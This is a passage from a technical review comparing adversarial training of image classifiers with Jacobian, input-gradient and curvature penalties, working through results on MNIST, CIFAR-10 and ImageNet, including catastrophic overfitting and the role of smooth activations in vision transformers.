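Roth and colleagues describe two ways to penalise the local spectral norm. The first computes the dominant direction v by the power method and adds (λ̃/2)σ(J(x))², which uses only the derivatives at x. The second moves the input a distance ε along v and adds

(λ/2)‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖₂².

Inside one linear region the two forms are equal if λ̃ = λε². They found the second slightly more stable numerically, but they do not state which one they used in the main experiments. It was almost certainly the second, because their settings list ε = 1.75 for the spectral norm penalty and only the second form contains a radius. With λ = 0.03 for the smaller network, the equivalent λ̃ would be about 0.09.

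The difference matters outside the linear region. For example, suppose a function of one variable has slope 1 up to x = 0.05 and slope 10 beyond it, with a training point at x = 0. The derivative there is 1, so the first form predicts a change of 0.1 at radius 0.1, but the actual change is 0.55. The first form therefore penalises a squared change of 0.01, while the second penalises about 0.30 if v points to the right. If v points to the left, the second form also misses the steep part. The power method can return either sign, because the Jacobian stretches v and −v equally.

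The second form penalises the network's behaviour at perturbed inputs, at the same distance as in standard adversarial training, so both methods are types of adversarial training. Standard adversarial training searches for the worst input with ten gradient steps and applies cross-entropy there, while the penalty method uses the derivatives at x to choose the perturbed input and penalises the change in the logits. Their similar robustness shows that the dominant singular direction is about as useful for training as an iterative attack, and that the choice between the two losses mattered little on these data sets. It does not show that penalising derivatives at the training points alone would give the same robustness at a radius of 1.75.

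The trained networks may be nearly linear within the ball, in which case both forms of the penalty have almost the same value on them. But they may be nearly linear because they were trained with the second form, which penalises changes at that distance. To test this, one would have to train with the first form to the same clean accuracy and compare the robustness curves. Roth and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

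They also trained networks on mixtures of the two objectives and found that they could continuously trade one objective off against the other. That result leaves the same question open, because if two kinds of training on perturbed inputs each produce robust networks, any mixture of them should too.

### Other evidence on Jacobian penalties

Some earlier measurements suggest that adversarial training and an explicit Jacobian penalty can lead to rather different Jacobians. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) gives the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian for networks trained on MNIST, both at the original images and at copies attacked with DeepFool, a method that looks for the nearest decision boundary.

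| Training | Original images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.0315 | 0.055 |
| Both | 0.0301 | 0.0545 |

Adversarial training reduced the Jacobian norm at attacked images compared with ordinary training, as expected from an implicit penalty. The explicit penalty reduced the norm much further, and adding adversarial training to it made little difference. The networks were not matched for clean accuracy or penalty strength, so the gap may only mean that the explicit penalty was stronger. The results do show that a network can have a small Jacobian without adversarial training.

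Roth and colleagues expect a Frobenius penalty to work less well than a spectral one, because it also shrinks the Jacobian in directions that a worst-case attacker does not use. They describe the Frobenius norm as the sum of all singular values, but it is the square root of the sum of their squares. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten logits, so its Jacobian has at most ten non-zero singular values and its Frobenius norm is at most √10 ≈ 3.2 times its spectral norm. This limits the difference between the two penalties. The experiments did not include a Frobenius penalty.

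A later method, from *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022), penalises the exact spectral norm of the Jacobian instead of an upper bound. It generalised better than earlier spectral penalties and still defended well against natural and adversarial noise. The paper also concludes that some earlier reasoning about the strong adversarial protection from Jacobian penalties can be misleading. This caution concerns the general argument and does not settle the CIFAR-10 comparison. The function with slopes 1 and 10 shows one way the argument can fail, since a small derivative at a data point does not rule out a steep stretch nearby.

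*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) links the Jacobian penalty to adversarial training through a first-order approximation, then trains on the penalised loss itself. Its guarantees for new data therefore apply to the objective that the network minimises, and they do not depend on how closely the penalised loss approximates the adversarial loss. Earlier theories often analysed a simplified loss while training still used projected gradient attacks.

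### Estimating the penalty from the trained weights

The evidence so far comes from comparing two trained networks. A more direct approach is to ask which penalty would explain the weights of a single network. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a general method for this, called gradient matching, in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*.

Suppose that training ends at weights ŵ that do not minimise the ordinary loss L. If ŵ minimises L + R for some penalty R, the two gradients must cancel at ŵ, so ∇R = −∇L. One chooses a family of candidate penalties, computes their gradients with respect to the weights at ŵ, and fits their strengths by least squares. The fit measure is

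R²_grad = 1 − ‖∇L + ∇R‖² / ‖∇L‖²,

which is 1 if the fitted penalty explains the whole gradient of the loss and 0 if it explains none of it.

R²_grad gives the right answer on the earlier linear examples. With two Gaussian features of variance 1 and 0.01, adversarial training at radius 0.1 gave weights of about (0.96, 0.18). Both coordinates of the gradient imply a ridge strength of 0.045, so R²_grad is 1. On the data set of two examples, adversarial training at radius 0.5 gave weights of (0.6, 0.8). The first coordinate of the gradient implies a ridge strength of 0 and the second implies 0.19, so no ridge penalty gives these weights. The best compromise is 0.12, with an R²_grad of 0.64.

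Rudoler and colleagues tested the method on four other problems but did not apply it to adversarial training. It recovered known ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties in ReLU networks when the penalties were of intermediate strength. Its results also matched theory for early stopping of gradient descent in linear regression and for the implicit effect of gradient descent's step size. For dropout, which switches off random units during training, a single ridge penalty explained only a small part of the gradient in networks trained on MNIST, and retraining with that penalty instead of dropout did not recover the original test performance.

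The experiment on early stopping shows that matching the weights does not identify the penalty. The theoretical penalty is a quadratic form with 55 free numbers for ten weights, but one trained model gives only ten equations. When Rudoler and colleagues allowed a separate ridge strength for each weight, the fitted penalty differed from the theoretical one but reproduced the weights exactly. With one free strength per non-zero weight, the gradients can always cancel, so a perfect fit is weak evidence about the cause. Recovering the full matrix took models trained on about ten data sets.

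Adversarial training is in one way an easier case than those already tried. Its implicit penalty is the attacked loss minus the ordinary loss, and one can compute the gradients of both at every training step without assuming that training has converged. One would then regress the difference between these gradients on the gradients of candidate penalties, such as the average local spectral norm, the average norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input, and the product of the layers' spectral norms. A high R²_grad for the local spectral norm at a radius of 1.75 would support the correspondence, using a penalty that is computed without evaluating anything at perturbed inputs.

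The result would need careful interpretation, because penalties with nearly parallel gradients are hard to tell apart. In linear regression, the gradients of ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖₂² are exactly parallel, so comparing gradients at a single set of weights cannot distinguish them. The gradients of the local spectral norm and its square, averaged over many inputs, are not exactly parallel but may be close. Rudoler and colleagues also warn that a good match at one set of weights does not show that retraining with the penalty leads to the same network. Showing this for the Jacobian penalty would still take a comparison like the one Roth and colleagues made, with a penalty that uses only the derivatives at x.

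## Input-gradient penalties and the curvature of the loss

Most adversarial training uses attacks on the cross-entropy loss rather than the logits. To first order in the radius, this is equivalent to penalising a norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. At radii of one or two steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, this penalty nearly matches adversarial training. At 8/255, a typical radius for CIFAR-10, it does much worse because the loss curves inside the perturbation ball. The penalties that do better at this radius also penalise the curvature.

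### The expansion and its remainder

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at input x, g its gradient with respect to x, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a smooth loss,

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms.

The linear term gives the estimate ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗ for the worst-case loss, and at small radii most of the error comes from the second-order term in H.

For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, g is the weight vector times the wrong-label probability p = 1/(1 + e^m), up to a sign, where m is the margin. Expanding the exact margin formula in ε gives

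log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖∗))) = log(1 + e^(−m)) + εp‖w‖∗ + ½ε²p(1 − p)‖w‖∗² + …

The second term on the right is ε‖g‖∗, so the gradient penalty is the small-radius limit of adversarial training. The table shows how accurate this approximation is for the two examples from the section on linear classification, where ε‖w‖∗ = 0.5.

| Margin | Exact increase in loss | First-order estimate | With the curvature term |
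|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0303 | 0.0237 | 0.0294 |
| 0.2 | 0.2562 | 0.2251 | 0.2560 |

The first-order estimate is accurate only if ε‖w‖∗, the drop in the margin, is small, and a small ε does not guarantee this. Suppose an example has margin 10, the weights have ‖w‖∗ = 100, and ε = 0.1. The attack reduces the margin to 0 and raises the loss to 0.69, but the first-order estimate of the increase is 0.0005. The gradient is tiny because the model is confident, but the loss is steep a short distance away. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it is the main reason they distrust defences that work by making gradients small.

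In a deep network, the input gradient g also shrinks on examples that the network fits well, so a penalty on g weakens on those examples, whereas a penalty on the operator norm of the Jacobian does not.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the correspondence formally in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To first order, training on the average of the ordinary and attacked losses, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, adds (ε/2)‖g‖∗ to the ordinary loss. Training on the attacked loss alone adds ε‖g‖∗.

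Many implementations penalise ‖g‖∗² instead, which corresponds to a different limit on the attacker. The attacker has the shared budget from linear regression, which can be divided among the examples as long as the root mean square of the perturbation sizes is at most ε. The first-order gain is largest when each example's share is proportional to its gradient norm, and it then equals ε times the root mean square of the gradient norms.

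Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, obtain the square by charging the attacker s²/(2τ) for moving an input a distance s. If the curvature is at most C, the attacker gains at most

s‖g‖∗ + Cs²/2 − s²/(2τ),

and the largest value of this over s is τ‖g‖∗²/(2(1 − τC)), provided that τC < 1. Curvature therefore increases the penalty strength needed to cover a given attacker. Once τ reaches 1/C, no penalty on the gradient alone gives a bound. In practice one tunes a single strength and never estimates C, which hides how close training is to that limit.

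### Larger images and larger gradients

The first-order estimate also predicts how vulnerability grows with the number of input values d. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued from a linear model that it grows in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d, because standard initialisation gives a unit with d inputs weights of typical size 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so it changes the output by about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

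They prove the same scaling for any ReLU network with fully connected or convolutional layers and no residual connections. The proof assumes independent random weights and units that are off half the time, so it applies only to networks before training.

To test whether the prediction holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which multiplies √d by up to eight. They then trained networks with projected gradient attacks of various strengths. With weak adversarial training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on held-out images grew in proportion to √d. Stronger training reduced this growth and eventually removed it. Ordinary accuracy did not depend on image size. The test attacks had a radius of only 0.08% of the pixel range, or 0.2/255.

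Copied pixels add no information, so this experiment isolates the effect of dimension. On high-resolution ImageNet images, adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at full resolution than on shrunken copies. Extra pixels are therefore not harmful in themselves if training controls the gradient.

Controlling the gradient norm on the training set does not necessarily control it elsewhere. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the average norm fell on the training images as training went on but rose on the test images.

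### Two ways to compute the penalty

Training with a gradient penalty requires the derivative of ‖g‖ with respect to the weights, and g is itself a derivative. In 1991, Drucker and LeCun computed this with double backpropagation, in which one backward pass computes g and a second runs backwards through the whole first computation. This gives the exact derivative of the penalty but requires second derivatives and a larger computational graph.

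Finlay and Oberman use finite differences instead. They compute g, rescale it to a unit vector u, and treat u as a constant from then on. The penalty is

((ℓ(x + hu) − ℓ(x))/h)²,

where h is a small step. For a smooth loss and small h, this is close to ‖g‖₂², and its derivative takes only one more ordinary backward pass. For ℓ∞ attacks, u is the vector of signs of g divided by √d, which gives ‖g‖₁² up to a factor of d. On CIFAR-10 networks this was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation.

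The two versions differ if the loss is curved. Double backpropagation penalises the slope at x, whereas the finite difference penalises the change in loss over a distance h, which includes some curvature. Finlay and Oberman count this as an advantage, because a small gradient protects only if the linear approximation is also accurate. But their step was h = 0.01, about 170 times shorter than a perturbation of 8/255 in each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, which has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. They did find that the error of the linear approximation fell after training with the penalty, so the penalty does limit curvature to some extent, but the method does not target curvature at the attack radius.

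### Results under attack

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) ran an early test of the gradient penalty as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They used double backpropagation to train small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letter images. They compared the penalty with adversarial training by the fast gradient sign method at radius 0.3. The attacks were mostly single gradient steps, often computed on one network and applied to another.

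Under transferred attacks, adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at radii up to 0.3, and the gradient penalty was generally better beyond that. Ross and Doshi-Velez conclude that the penalty increases robustness at least as much as adversarial training does. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the penalised networks, in their words, "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", which are computed on the network under test.

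They did not report accuracy under iterative attacks, because the attacked images often came to look like the attacker's target class. In a study with 11 people, participants chose the target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the MNIST images made to fool the penalised network, against 2.0% for an undefended one. This suggests that fooling the penalised network took more meaningful changes to the image, though the study was small and the attack had no fixed radius.

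Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used iterative attacks to compare the methods on CIFAR-10 with a six-layer convolutional network. They trained it with ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, with single-step attacks and with seven-step projected gradient attacks, each over a range of strengths. All the methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at a test radius of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255.

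The choice between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norm of the gradient also made almost no difference, whereas in linear models it can determine which features a model uses. The two norms were nearly proportional across all the trained networks, as one would expect if no small group of pixels dominates the gradient.

Finlay and Oberman tested larger radii. They trained a 34-layer ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images with four methods, including projected gradient ascent and an attack that uses no gradients. For each image they kept the smallest successful perturbation, so gradient masking could not easily inflate the measured robustness. The table shows the share of images misclassified.

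| Training | No attack | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 hours |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 hours |
| Squared ℓ1 gradient penalty, weak | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5.2 hours |
| Squared ℓ1 gradient penalty, strong | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 hours |

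Finlay and Oberman describe the gap to adversarial training as about 5%. That is right for the network adversarially trained at 2/255, which has a lower error than the strongly penalised network in every column. At an attack radius of 8/255, however, the better adversarially trained network is almost 13 points ahead, though it has a much higher error without an attack. The remaining advantage of the penalty is that it takes half the training time.

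They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, at a time when adversarial training on ImageNet took dozens or hundreds of processors. With the stronger ℓ2 penalty, the top-5 error (the share of images whose label is not among the five highest-scoring classes) rose from 6.9% to 10.3% without an attack. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it fell from 90.2% to 52.8% at radius 2/255 but was still 95.9% at 8/255. The penalty was dual to ℓ2 attacks, not ℓ∞ attacks, and the experiment had no adversarially trained network for comparison.

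### One gradient against many steps

Roth and colleagues expect gradient penalties, which rely on a single backward pass, to protect poorly against iterative attacks, whereas Finlay and Oberman conclude that the penalty is competitive with adversarial training. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. In Finlay and Oberman's table, the penalty does protect against iterative attacks, lowering the error at 8/255 from 98.9% to 58.7%. It is competitive with adversarial training at 2/255 but clearly worse at 8/255.

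The radius explains most of this. Extra attack steps help to the extent that the gradient changes as the input moves. Across a ball of radius 1.3/255 or 2/255 it changes little, so one gradient describes the loss nearly as well as ten. Roth and colleagues worked at 8/255 and at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, which is about the ℓ2 length of the largest ℓ∞ perturbation at 8/255. At that distance, the gradient at x is a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the ball unless training has made the loss nearly linear.

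### The sudden failure of single-step training

Single-step training with the fast gradient sign perturbation ε sign(g) matches the penalty ε‖g‖₁ to first order, but curvature affects the two objectives differently.

Suppose the loss along some input direction is 0.2 + t − 300t³, where t is the displacement, and the attack radius is 0.1. The slope at t = 0 is 1, so a single-step attack moves to t = 0.1, where the loss is 0. The true worst case is 0.4, at t = −0.1. A gradient penalty would estimate the worst case as 0.3, which is too low but still gives training something to reduce. Single-step adversarial training has nothing left to reduce at this example, although the model is vulnerable.

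Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under a projected gradient attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within an epoch, while accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the loss under the projected gradient attack had averaged at most 1.05 times the loss under the single-step attack. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting.

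Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how linear the loss is with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradients at x and at a random point in the ball around x. It is 1 if the gradient has the same direction throughout the ball. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at a random point in the ball became, on average, almost perpendicular to the gradient at x.

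The same failure occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, trained at 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, so a tiny change to the image switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

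Alignment is high before training. In a randomly initialised one-layer network with many filters and image patches, it is provably at least 0.5 at any radius and close to 1 at small radii. An untrained ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85. Single-step training therefore works at first and fails only once the network has learned weights that make the loss strongly non-linear.

The radius at which single-step training fails depends on the data and the details of the attack. On CIFAR-10, plain single-step training worked up to 6/255. Starting the attack from a random point in the ball extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was again 0%. On SVHN, the methods performed about equally up to 4/255 and diverged beyond it. On ImageNet, plain single-step training worked at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, while the version with a random start failed at 6/255. Each ImageNet result comes from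 one run, so this reversal of the CIFAR-10 ordering may not be reliable.

An earlier explanation for the benefit of the random start was that it makes the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that it mainly makes them shorter. If the attack starts at a uniformly random point and takes a step of size α, the root mean square ℓ2 length of the final perturbation is

√d × √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

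For the recommended α = 1.25ε, this is 0.89 times the length of the plain single-step perturbation, so at ε = 8/255 it is comparable to a plain step of about 7/255. With early stopping, plain training reached 45.4% accuracy under attack with that shorter step and 36.4% with a full step, while training with the random start reached 45.6%. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations.

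Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment. The penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients, not their size, so it penalises non-linearity without directly shrinking the gradient. The table compares GradAlign with other ways of training the same network on CIFAR-10, without early stopping. The attack uses 50 steps from each of ten starting points.

| Training | No attack (trained at 8/255) | Attacked at 8/255 | Attacked at 16/255 |
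|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Single-step, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| Single-step + squared ℓ2 gradient penalty | 77.5% | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| Single-step + GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step | 82.2% | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step | 81.9% | 50.0% | 33.2% |

Adding an ordinary gradient penalty also prevents the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255 it does so only in some runs, and the standard deviation of the accuracy across random seeds was 11 points. Limiting the size of the gradient at x therefore does not reliably keep the loss linear over a large ball. Two-step training also fails in some runs at 16/255, so the problem is not limited to single-step attacks.

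GradAlign showed no collapse even at 32/255, although the network classified only 23% of clean images correctly at that perturbation size. GradAlign also needs double backpropagation, which makes single-step training about three times slower and removes much of the time saved by using a single step.

### Penalising the curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so exact second derivatives at a point give little information about the loss a short distance away. They therefore estimated the Hessian from the change in the gradient over a finite step. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the largest eigenvalues of this Hessian, which measure the strongest curvature, fell sharply when they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples.

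A flatter loss also makes a single-step attack nearly as effective as a multi-step one. At a radius of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under a single-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps. After fine-tuning, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%, respectively. The first-order description predicts such a small gap when it is accurate.

They also prove how curvature shortens the distance to a misclassification, assuming that the loss is quadratic near x. Let c be the increase in loss needed for a misclassification and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that succeeds has length at least

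(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

For c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the first-order prediction of the distance is 1. The bound is 0.5 with ν = 4 and 1/3 with ν = 12. It is exact if the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. In the fine-tuned network the two directions were nearly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.90, compared with 0.43 in the original network and about 0.02 for two random directions.

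CURE penalises the squared difference between the gradient at x and the gradient at a nearby point. Doing this in every direction would take a lot of computation, so CURE uses a direction in which the curvature is likely to be high. Andriushchenko and Flammarion write the penalty with the single-step attack point as the nearby point. CURE adds no term for the size of the gradient and does not train on the loss at attacked images.

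Under a 20-step attack at 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 36.3% accuracy when trained with CURE, 43.7% after adversarial training and 0.0% after ordinary training. A wide residual network reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe CURE as on par with adversarial training, which is generous for gaps of 4 to 7 points. The results still support their claim that lower curvature is a cause of robustness and not only a side effect, because CURE made the network much more robust without training on the attacked loss.

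CURE also helps single-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined the two and got 47.3% accuracy under attack at radius 8/255 and 25.4% at 16/255. At the larger radius, CURE was far better and more stable than the ordinary gradient penalty, but somewhat worse than GradAlign.

### Penalising the error of the linear approximation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the error of the first-order expansion itself. They define

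γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ| over the ball,

which is zero if the loss is linear there. The worst-case loss is then at most ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗ + γ. They measured γ during adversarial training of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With one or two attack steps, γ was of order 10, so the first-order estimate was useless. With four or more steps it was of order 0.1.

It may seem odd that methods like CURE can ignore the size of the gradient, but for the cross-entropy loss a small γ already limits it. The loss is never negative, and if δ is an allowed perturbation then so is −δ. Hence

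0 ≤ ℓ(x − δ) ≤ ℓ(x) − g·δ + γ,

so g·δ is at most ℓ(x) + γ, and the worst-case loss is at most 2ℓ(x) + 2γ. If the network fits an example well and its loss is nearly linear around it, the gradient must be small, since otherwise the loss would fall below zero on the other side. The converse fails. The confident linear classifier with margin 10 has a tiny loss and a tiny gradient but a γ of about 0.69. Qin and colleagues derive a related bound under some approximations and confirm in experiments that penalising γ alone is enough, though adding a gradient term worked better on some data sets, especially ImageNet.

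The full objective is the ordinary loss plus λγ plus μ|g·δ|, where δ is the point where the linear approximation is worst. Finding δ takes an iterative search, as in adversarial training, but needs fewer steps. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for a wide residual network with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU. TRADES also adds a regularising term to the training loss. The strongest attack tries every wrong class in turn.

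| Training | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.3% | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| Local linearity | 86.3% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training scores best under the weak attack but loses 8 points as the attack gets stronger. The local linearity penalty loses less than 4 points and scores higher under the strongest attack. Testing with only the weak attack would have reversed this ranking, which is a reason to be cautious about the older gradient-penalty results.

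On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues report 47% accuracy under a strong attack at radius 4/255, and training five times faster than adversarial training on 128 specialised processors. Finlay and Oberman's best network reached 47% top-5 accuracy at half that radius. The networks and computing budgets differ greatly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that penalising the gradient at x was not sufficient at that scale.

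The local linearity penalty's advantage over adversarial training depends on the amount of computation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that with only two search steps it reached 44.5% on CIFAR-10, while their own two-step adversarial training reached 48.4% with a smaller network. They estimate that the difference in attacks accounts for only about one percentage point of the gap.

Methods that penalise the error of the linear approximation differ from the original gradient penalty because they evaluate the loss or its gradient at a perturbed input, often at the full attack radius. They are therefore forms of training on perturbed inputs, like the version of the spectral norm penalty that Roth and colleagues probably used. To prevent catastrophic overfitting, *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a penalty on the linear approximation error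 to adversarial training and rescales the attack step.

One can also limit curvature without perturbed inputs. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives an upper bound on a network's curvature from its layers. If no layer can increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, the bound is the sum of the layers' curvature constants, which takes little computation to evaluate or penalise during training. Like the product of the layers' spectral norms, this bound holds at every input but may be far too large near the data.

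## Gradient penalties for vision transformers on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with a penalty similar to Finlay and Oberman's, which is applied to the gradient at each training image. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information across them by learned weighted averaging. Under a strong attack at radius 4/255, the network classified about 52% of images correctly, compared with 56% after adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman's penalty had left a ResNet-50 with little robustness on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba attribute the improvement mainly to their network's smooth activation functions.

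### The loss and the baseline

For each training image x, they minimise

0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖g‖₁,

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, g its gradient with respect to the input, ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225. The division by σ is a change of units, because ImageNet networks receive pixel values divided by their standard deviation. They differentiate the penalty by double backpropagation, and no perturbed image enters the loss.

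With equal weights on the two terms, this would be the first-order approximation to adversarial training at radius 4/255. The weights 0.8 and 1.2 make the penalty 1.5 times as strong, which corresponds to a radius of 6/255 and leaves some allowance for curvature.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the base-size Swin Transformer (Swin-B), which has about 88 million weights. They started from a network that others had trained on ordinary images and trained it with the gradient penalty for another 100 epochs. They trained the adversarial baseline from the same start for the same number of epochs, perturbing its training images with three steps of projected gradient ascent at radius 4/255. The two recipes were otherwise nearly the same, but the penalised network needed half the learning rate.

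They tested both networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and the time per training batch.

| Training | No attack | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
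| Adversarial, 4/255 | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

Training with the gradient penalty takes 63% of the time of adversarial training. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch, and each attack step adds another pair, so adversarial training with a three-step attack needs eight passes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five for the gradient penalty.

Raising the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the loss weight to 0.6 increased accuracy under attack to 52.5% but reduced clean accuracy to about 76.2%. Interpolating between the two penalised networks gives about 52% under attack at the baseline's clean accuracy of 77.2%. The gap at matched clean accuracy is therefore about four points.

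### Checks for gradient masking

If the penalty only masked the gradient, attacks that avoid the network's own gradients should succeed more often than attacks that use them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed perturbations on the adversarially trained network and applied them to the penalised one, which classified 63.6% of images correctly. Perturbations from 100 gradient steps on the penalised network itself lowered its accuracy to 54%. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack raised its success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08 points. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation radius grew. Gradient masking is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result.

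The penalty also avoided the collapse that affects single-step adversarial training, although the two objectives agree to first order. A Swin-B trained with single-step attacks from random starting points collapsed after epoch 43. At epoch 57 it classified 52% of images correctly under a single-step attack but 9.8% under 100 steps. Just before the collapse, it was already 0.8 points less accurate than the penalised network under a ten-step attack.

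### Why a ReLU network is hard to penalise

Earlier work on gradient penalties mostly used networks with ReLU units, whereas transformers usually use GeLU units. A GeLU unit outputs zΦ(z) for an input z, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This output is close to ReLU's when |z| is large but has no kink at zero.

Consider a network with a single hidden unit,

f(x) = 10 × max(0, x − 0.05),

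and a training point at x = 0. The unit is off there, so the slope is 0. Beyond x = 0.05 the slope is 10, and a perturbation of 0.1 raises the output by 0.5. A penalty on the slope at 0 is zero, and so are its derivatives with respect to the weights, so training does nothing about the steep part.

If a GeLU unit replaces the ReLU, the slope at 0 is 4.6, so the first-order estimate of the change over a distance of 0.1 is 0.46. The true change is again 0.5. The GeLU switches on gradually, so the slope at the training point already reflects much of the steepness nearby.

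A second difficulty is optimising the penalty. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps when a change to the weights switches a unit on or off, but double backpropagation differentiates the penalty as if every unit's state were fixed. A training step that would lower the penalty with the units fixed can therefore raise it by switching some of them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues similarly argue that because the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, Taylor's theorem may not hold for the penalty and gradient descent is not guaranteed to lower it.

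Smooth units are not a guarantee either. The ReLU function above does not change if we write it as 0.1 × max(0, 100x − 5). If we replace the ReLU in this second form with a GeLU, the input to the unit at x = 0 is −5, where the GeLU is almost flat. The function's slope at x = 0 is then about −0.00007, yet a perturbation of 0.1 still raises the output by 0.5. A smooth activation helps only if the input to each unit does not change too much across the ball. The penalty at the training point does not enforce this, so it has to come from something else, such as weight decay or the normalisation layers.

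### Swapping the activation functions

To test the role of smoothness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pre-trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLU units with GeLU or SiLU units, which are both smooth. This reduced accuracy to zero, so they first fine-tuned each network, including the unchanged ReLU network, for three epochs on ordinary images. They then trained one copy of each for 50 epochs with the gradient penalty and another with three-step adversarial training. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under AutoAttack at 4/255.

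| Activation | Gradient penalty, no attack | Gradient penalty, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raises robust accuracy by 23 points for the penalised network but by only one point for the adversarially trained one. With either smooth activation, the penalty comes within three points of adversarial training. The penalty can therefore work without a transformer.

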